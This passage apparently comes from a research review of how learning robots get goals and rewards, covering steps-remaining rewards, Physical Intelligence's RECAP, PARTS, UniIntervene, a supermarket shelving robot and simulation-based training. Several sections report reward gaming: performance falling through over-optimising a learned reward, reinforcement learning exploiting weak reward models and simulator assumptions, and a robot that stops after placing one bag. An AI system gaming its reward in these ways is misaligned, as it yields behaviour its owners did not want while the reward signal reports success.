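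*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) comes closest to free choice of tasks. Its prompt tells a language model to act as a child of three or four and propose one simple thing to do, given the robot's skills and past failures. The prompt also contains a catalogue of building blocks and a list of known limitations to check each proposal against.

SOAR needed a task list partly because its VLM was weak. The VLM that FIND used in 2026 was rarely wrong about which tasks were possible, but FIND also used a fixed list. Even with better vision, there are two other reasons for a list. The robot must have some chance of succeeding, and somebody should want the result.

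### Steps remaining as a reward

A robot that practises many tasks also needs a reward for each of them, and a policy can supply one itself. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, a Google DeepMind project completed in April 2024, trained a VLM on demonstrations to do two things. It predicted the next action, and it predicted how many steps remained until the goal. If d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from the camera view o to the goal g, the reward for one step is

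r = d(before) − d(after)

and the attempt counts as a success once d falls below a small threshold. Suppose the model expects 40 more steps to open the drawer. A good movement that brings this down to 37 earns 3. If the gripper then slips and the estimate jumps to 55, the robot loses 18. A frozen copy of the model gives the rewards, so the policy can't change them as it learns.

This reward is closely related to the potential-based hints described earlier. Let V = −d, so that V is higher when fewer steps remain. Then

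r = (1 − γ)·V(after) + [γ·V(after) − V(before)]

The part in square brackets is a potential-based hint that doesn't affect which policy is best. The first part is the actual goal. With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, it penalizes the robot at every step by a tenth of the number of steps remaining. The robot therefore learns to quickly reach situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. It can become faster than they were, but its progress is still measured by how soon they would have finished.

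On a real tabletop where robot arms pushed one block to another, practice raised success from about 63% to 88%. The practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded attempts, whereas imitation alone did about as well with 20% of the demonstrations as with 80%. One person watched three or four robots for around 20 hours and stepped in when a block fell off the table or a station had not been shuffled for five minutes.

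The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which the tabletop demonstrations had never included. A banana spins when pushed in the wrong place. In about eight hours on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the arms learned to push at the middle or the tips. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this as acquiring a new skill far beyond the demonstrations. That is a fair description of the technique, since the movements were new. But the task was still to push an object to a named place, the robots succeeded more than half the time from the start, and people had chosen both the banana and the instructions.

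The signal also has limits. In a simulated insertion task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the team added a bonus based on the simulator's success test. Practising past peak performance could also lower the success rate. The researchers suspect this comes from overoptimising the reward.

### How much of this is new skill?

| System | Who chose the practice tasks | Result on real robots |
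|---|---|---|
| MT-Opt | People | 58% average on 12 tasks, then 92% and 79% on two added ones |
| AutoRT | A language model, under written rules | Over 6,650 instructions tried; a retrained policy reached 12.5% and 30% on two tests |
| SOAR | A VLM, from 36 tasks that people wrote | 28% to 57% over ten scenes |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | People | 63% to 85% with an unfamiliar object |

*AutoRT*, the system with the freest choice of tasks, produced the weakest skills, and the large gains came on tasks that people had picked. The comparison is rough, since *AutoRT* aimed for varied data and its robots worked in cluttered offices. Still, the number of instructions a robot has tried is a poor measure of how many skills it has. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey, describes a more encouraging later result. A model retrained on its own checked attempts succeeded in 60% of real trials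 on a two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none.

None of the four studies in the table asked the people who would live or work with a robot which new skills they wanted it to have. The nearest evidence is a test of whether *AutoRT* proposed tasks relevant to a request, such as collecting gardening tasks. When the prompt included the request, 61% of the proposals were relevant. Without it, 83% were feasible but only 28% were relevant, about the same share as for a program that paired verbs and objects at random. Common sense about what a robot can do is therefore not enough to identify the tasks somebody wants done.

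### Goals at the start, or only at the end?

Researchers disagree about whether people need to supply goals before a robot practises or only when they want to use it. The argument for waiting is that much of what a robot learns doesn't depend on the goal. Ibarz and colleagues describe *visual foresight*, in which robots handle hundreds of objects with no reward and learn to predict how the camera image will change after each movement. A person later supplies a goal image, and the robot searches for movements whose predicted result matches it. Using one such model, a robot could put an apple on a plate, fold shorts and cover an object with a towel. With MT-Opt, people could likewise define a new task after practice, by training a detector and relabelling old attempts.

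The case against undirected practice is partly that it spends time on tasks the owner doesn't care about. Suppose a kitchen allows 400 different tasks and the owner cares about 20. A robot that spreads 20,000 attempts evenly practices each task 50 times, whereas a robot given the owner's list practices each of the 20 tasks 1,000 times. To do as well on those 20, the first robot has to make up for having one-twentieth of the practice by applying what it learns from other tasks.

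The MT-Opt experiments show that such transfer occurs but depends on which tasks share data. A policy trained on all 12 tasks placed objects successfully 85% of the time, against 63% for one trained on two tasks with the same data. But when the team used every attempt as training data for every task, average success was 35%, compared with 58% when it shared attempts only among tasks that people had judged similar. Visual foresight has a related weakness, because its search can choose actions that score well only because the predictions are wrong, and its harder uses, such as sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, needed demonstrations.

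*SoK* (2026), a review of skills in language-model agents in general, calls skill discovery without human task definitions or success signals an open question, and finds that current systems start from a set curriculum or from demonstrations. This finding describes current practice and does not prove that robots need such a starting point. A direct test would give two identical robots the same practice time, provide only one with the owner's list of tasks, and then test both on those tasks.

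In either case, some goals, such as not breaking things, have to be set before training. A photograph of an open drawer, supplied afterwards, can't undo the damage a robot did during a month of free practice. Ahn and colleagues set up scenes with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people, and asked for tasks without giving any safety rules. Only 9 of the 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With written rules for both the proposals and the filter, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were acceptable, and a person still had to catch the other five.

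## How do robots that learn on the job get their goals today?

When a robot learns from real work, people choose its job. Someone then has to state the goal, label each attempt as a success or a failure, correct the robot when it goes wrong, and reset the scene. Recent systems have automated some of these four tasks, though not all the same ones.

### One reward for every job

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which presents RECAP, a method that improves a VLA in rounds. In each round, the robots attempt a task and people label the outcomes. In some attempts, an expert also takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. The program then retrains two networks on all the data collected so far, and the robots go back to work with the new policy.

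RECAP uses the same reward for every task:

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

The method doesn't discount later rewards, so the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The rule contains nothing specific to shirts or coffee, so all the information about a particular task comes from the success label. Whoever defines success therefore determines what the robot learns to do.

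The first network is a value function, which takes the camera images and the instruction and learns to predict the return. It resembles Ghasemipour and colleagues' estimate of the steps remaining, but RECAP's network learns from the robot's failures as well as from demonstrations, while they trained theirs only on demonstrations.

The second network is the policy. To show it which movements are worth repeating, the program calculates each movement's *advantage*, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted:

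A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

The robot acts 50 times a second, so this covers one second. Suppose a robot is reaching for the drawer and the value function expects 500 more steps, so V(before) is −500. The next second costs 50 steps whatever happens:

| What happens in that second | V(after) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes neatly around the handle | −400 | −50 − 400 + 500 = 50 |
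| The gripper moves closer at the usual pace | −450 | −50 − 450 + 500 = 0 |
| The gripper knocks the handle and slides off | −600 | −50 − 600 + 500 = −150 |

The program compares each advantage with a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recent experience counted as good. With a threshold of 20, only the neat grasp would pass. The policy then trains on all three movements, with "Advantage: positive" in its text input for the neat grasp and "Advantage: negative" for the other two. When the robot goes back to work, the program supplies the positive label, and the policy produces movements like the neat grasp.

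This lets the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two standard ways of improving a policy, using the same data on folding T-shirts and shorts. The policy trained with RECAP folded far more items per hour than the policies trained with the other two methods.

The failure penalty C also sets how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose a hasty pull saves 100 steps but makes failure 3 percentage points more likely. If C is 2,000, the extra risk adds an expected penalty of about 60 steps, so the hasty pull is worthwhile. If C is 5,000, it adds about 150, so the slower pull is better. An owner who cares about the glasses in the drawer would want a large C, and would also need broken glasses to count as failure.

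### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

The team tested RECAP on robots with two arms. For each job, people wrote a definition of success with a time limit:

| Job | What counts as success | Attempts used for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | Every step done in 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as spilled coffee | 414 alone, 429 with corrections |
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in 200 seconds | 300 alone in each of two rounds |
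| Mixed laundry, measured on button-up shirts | The item folded and stacked in 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections |
| Packaging boxes | A box folded, labelled and stacked in 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds |

On espresso and mixed laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Success rates reached at least 90% on every job except mixed laundry. Folding T-shirts and shorts was already reliable but became about 50% faster over two rounds. Box assembly got slower after the first round, then reached twice its original rate after the second.

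One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and the boxes were put to use at a factory. These runs are good evidence that the trained policies were robust, but they don't show a robot learning on its own for 13 hours, because RECAP retrains only between batches of attempts.

### A rule about collars

In another test, the team used RECAP to remove one specific mistake. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot folded an orange T-shirt and left the collar centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

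The collar test shows an advantage of putting the goal in the label. The team didn't need a formula for the collar's position, because raters only had to look at the shirt. However, somebody first had to notice the mistake and decide that it mattered.

It is less clear how much correction this took. The main text describes the result as learning without any interventions, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections among the data for this test. The 97% figure is therefore evidence that RECAP can remove a known mistake, but weaker evidence that it can do so from labels alone.

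### The human work behind the results

Amin and colleagues state that RECAP is "not fully autonomous" because people label the outcomes, correct the robot and reset the scene. People also recorded tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for the initial training. During practice, experts intervened in about half of the espresso attempts and more than a third of those on mixed laundry and boxes.

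If the 429 corrected espresso attempts each ran to the limit of 200 seconds, they took about 24 hours of an expert's attention. At that rate, the 20 tasks in the earlier example would take 480 hours, which a manufacturer could easily provide if one policy per task worked in all 100 homes. If every home needed its own corrections for every task, the total would be 48,000 hours. The laundry run in a new home suggests that some policies will transfer to other homes, but one home is a small sample.

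RECAP treats every human correction as good, whatever its calculated advantage. This is questionable because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators' corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the attempt, that the quality of corrections varies, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot was already nearly as fast as the operators. Corrections therefore help most with large early mistakes, while the reward is more useful for later refinement.

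A comparison from September 2026 suggests that robots learn better from human corrections and outcome labels together than from corrections alone. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on five tasks with lemons and blocks. Their method, RAPolicy, learns from human corrections and from a reward of 10 for success and 0 otherwise. Two hours of online training raised the policy's successes from 26 to 44 out of 50 test attempts. A method that only imitated corrections reached 35 in the same time and needed more human help. Most of RAPolicy's lead came from stacking the yellow block on the green one, where it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the other method in 3.

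RAPolicy also learns while the robot works, instead of waiting for a batch of attempts to finish. In separate tests, it improved a policy for plugging in a charger from 1 success in 20 attempts to 20, and a policy for wiping a whiteboard from 2 to 16.

### Rewarding only the difficult steps

Physical Intelligence followed RECAP in April 2026 with π0.7, a new general-purpose policy, and *RL Token*, a method that trains a small network to refine the VLA's movements without changing the VLA itself. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the human work in *RL Token*. In every attempt, a person decides when to hand control from the VLA to the smaller network, typically just before the hardest part of the task. People also label outcomes and reset the scene, but corrections are optional.

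Su and colleagues set out to reduce this work with their own system, PARTS. It starts from the observation that a long task succeeds only if every step does:

R = φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₙ

Each φ is 1 if that step succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose a robot opens the drawer in 90% of attempts, then grasps a spoon in 40% of those, then places the spoon in a cup in 30% of those. It would earn a reward for the whole task in only 11% of attempts. If grasping has its own reward, the robot earns it in 40% of its attempts at the grasp and keeps it even if it then fails to place the spoon in the cup.

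For each weak step, a person writes what the team calls a *contract*. It states when the step begins, which movements the robot may adjust and by how much, how much motion it may use, and what counts as success. Coding agents built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra turn the contract into programs that start the step, check whether it succeeded and reset it, much as ENPIRE's agents did. People check the programs' decisions on labelled recordings, and the agents revise the code. During practice, a small network learns to adjust the VLA's movements for that step only.

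The results came from tens of minutes of practice per task:

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten LEGO bricks | Share of bricks sorted in time | 54% | 82% |
| Moving a cable between routers | Full success | 50% | 95% |
| Putting two earbuds in their case | Full success | About 10% | About 40% |

PARTS did better than three other methods, including *RL Token* and EXPO-FT, with the same amount of robot practice time. However, Su and colleagues ran all the methods without human corrections, which somewhat disadvantaged *RL Token*, which can use them, and EXPO-FT, which normally does. Each result also comes from only 20 test attempts.

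Programs labelled every attempt with the LEGO bricks and the cable, but a person had to check the earbud labels because an earbud seated in its slot looks almost the same on camera as one resting on top. The robot also could not pull seated earbuds out of the case or pick up any that fell on the floor, so a person did this.

### A machine that steps in first

*UniIntervene* (June 2026) automates corrections instead of labels. It builds on the 2024 method of Luo and colleagues, in which an operator takes over when the robot struggles. A network estimates how close the robot is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates a risk from its recent progress. In simplified form,

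risk = (1 − V) × (total shortfall in progress over the last few steps)

Suppose the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for five steps, a shortfall of 0.10. At V = 0.3 the risk is 0.07, and at V = 0.9 it is 0.01, so the system is less likely to interrupt a robot that has nearly finished. When the risk is high enough, the system searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and finds a better one that followed it. A second policy then moves the robot towards that better situation.

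Teegavarapu and colleagues observed that people stepped in when progress stalled, which matches this trigger. Across five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. Folding a towel still needed a person for 24% of the steps.

The system depends on a good value estimate and on past interventions that resemble the current problem. According to the paper, recovery may be less reliable for new kinds of failure, and people still have to handle rare or unsafe ones. For example, a kitchen robot that has never seen a spoon jam a drawer might still need its owner's help.

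### The robot that stopped after one bag

RECAP's simple reward can also fail in a new job. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted it for DEED, a system in which a humanoid robot moves bags of crisps from a box to a supermarket shelf. They aim to use such robots in a working shop, but ran these tests in a replica with a real shelf and trolley.

The robot first learned from 81 demonstrations. It then went through two rounds of practice in the style of RECAP, with an operator stepping in when it behaved erratically or began to fail. These are the results from 50 attempts per policy, each at placing a single bag:

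| Policy | Success | Most bags in a row without a manual reset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0 |
| Careful fine-tuning | 32% | 4 |
| After one round of practice | 42% | 1 |
| After two rounds of practice | 22% | 1 |

Better data and engineering, such as extra cameras and smoother movements, accounted for the rise from 0 to 32%. The rise from 32% to 42% could be chance, since the 95% intervals for the two results overlap widely. The team suspects the second round made things worse because the robot's own attempts began to outweigh the demonstrations, which covered a wider range of good behaviour.

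The last column shows a problem with the objective. After either round of practice, the robot tended to place one bag and stop, because the reward defined the job as finished once a bag was placed. If a bag takes 600 steps and the value function assigns 0 to a placed bag, the value falls to perhaps −575 as the robot turns back towards the box, because most of the work on the next bag remains. Over one second, or 25 steps, the advantage of turning back is −25 − 575 − 0 = −600. The program therefore labels the movement as bad, and the policy learns to avoid it.

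This is much like the robot that opens a drawer once and leaves it open. Sala Sisó and colleagues worked around the problem by commanding the robot back to its starting position. They suggest dividing the job into smaller tasks in the value function, or marking the return movement as good. Either change requires a person to recognise that the goal was a full shelf rather than one bag.

### Who does what

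The table shows the human part in each system:

| System | States the goal | Labels outcomes | Corrects the robot | Resets the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | People | People | Experts, except on the simplest laundry job | People |
| *RL Token* | People | People | People, if they wish; they also hand over control in every attempt | People |
| *UniIntervene* | People | Main text doesn't say | A learned policy, then an operator | Main text doesn't say |
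| DEED | People | Paper doesn't say | An operator | A person commands the robot back to its start |
| RAPolicy | People | Paper doesn't say | An operator | Paper doesn't say |
| PARTS | People, in a contract for each weak step | Programs, with a person checking the earbuds | Nobody | The robot where it can, otherwise a person |

In every row of the table, people state the goal, as they did for FIND. The other three columns vary. PARTS has automated the most, on tasks that last two minutes or less and have clear physical outcomes.

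The blank answers about labels and resets also matter, because a buyer who wants to know how much work a learning robot will create needs those figures as much as its success rate.

### The case for learning in simulation

Some roboticists think correcting and labelling real robots task by task is the wrong approach. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robot learning will develop as language models did. Those models first imitated huge amounts of web text, then carefully chosen examples, and later practised by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Vedder places robot learning between the first two stages and expects the third to take place in conventional physics simulators, using scenes copied from the real world. He considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and the estimate of 48,000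 hours for separate corrections in 100 homes supports this view.

Simulation also provides the exact measurements and instant resets that a home lacks, and a robot can break any number of simulated glasses without doing real damage.

Practice in simulation is also fast. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure used simulation to teach a humanoid to walk. Figure said it collected years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the policy then worked on the real robot without changes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that turns one physical task into many simulated versions for training and testing. World Labs argues that failures on real hardware are slow to find and expensive to recover from.

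### What a simulation still needs

The strategy suits walking, but Lee adds that it works less well for many other tasks. The usual explanation is the *reality gap*, the mismatch between simulated and real behaviour, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) review in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Making espresso and doing laundry involve liquids and cloth, which are harder to simulate than rigid blocks. Simulators can model deformable objects, but slowly, according to slides from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning.

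Developers must also specify the goals when a robot trains in simulation. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* explain that developers must add task definitions, reset logic and reward code to the physics program. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes current methods as brittle and dependent on "extensive per-task engineering" of rewards and training stages. If every task in every home needed its own simulation, developers would have to build 2,000 simulated scenes in addition to the 2,000 rewards in the earlier example.

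Coding agents may weaken this objection. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues in which agents build the simulated scenes and write the rewards without any demonstrations. If a robot fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the box's shape, produce dozens of variations and rewrite the reward. O'Shei worries that the robot then learns to exploit the simulator's assumptions instead of coping with real friction, loose gears and noisy sensors, so people still have to test the policy on hardware.

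A general reward model could take over the scoring in either setting. But according to the slides from Stanford, reinforcement learning will exploit any weakness in such a model, as it did with the wrong drawer, and the worst case is that humans label everything.

### What imitation still needs

The first half of Vedder's plan, imitation at scale, needs no reward function. People convey the goal by choosing what to demonstrate and which recordings to keep. Sala Sisó and colleagues, for example, cut failures and hesitation, and kept only efficient, successful movements and useful recoveries. They judged what counted as good behaviour before training instead of after each attempt.

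Demonstrations are also expensive. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that remote control requires a real robot and a person to operate it. The operator often can't feel what the robot touches, and only some of the data is useful. Recording 10,000 hours takes one person about five working years. A company can spread that cost over many tasks and robots, whereas corrections for one kitchen may help nowhere else.

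RECAP also begins with imitation and continues with reinforcement learning, so the two sides mainly disagree about where the trial and error should happen. Simulation currently has the stronger case for walking and for tasks with rigid objects that a program can model well. For long jobs with cloth and liquids, the RECAP results are strong evidence for practice on real robots, while Vedder's argument is still largely a forecast.

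Both approaches still require a person to decide what counts as success, such as that a folded shirt's collar should face up. In a simulation, a line of code would check this rule against the position of the simulated cloth, and it could check millions of attempts at almost no cost. In Physical Intelligence's experiment, people used the rule to judge real shirts.
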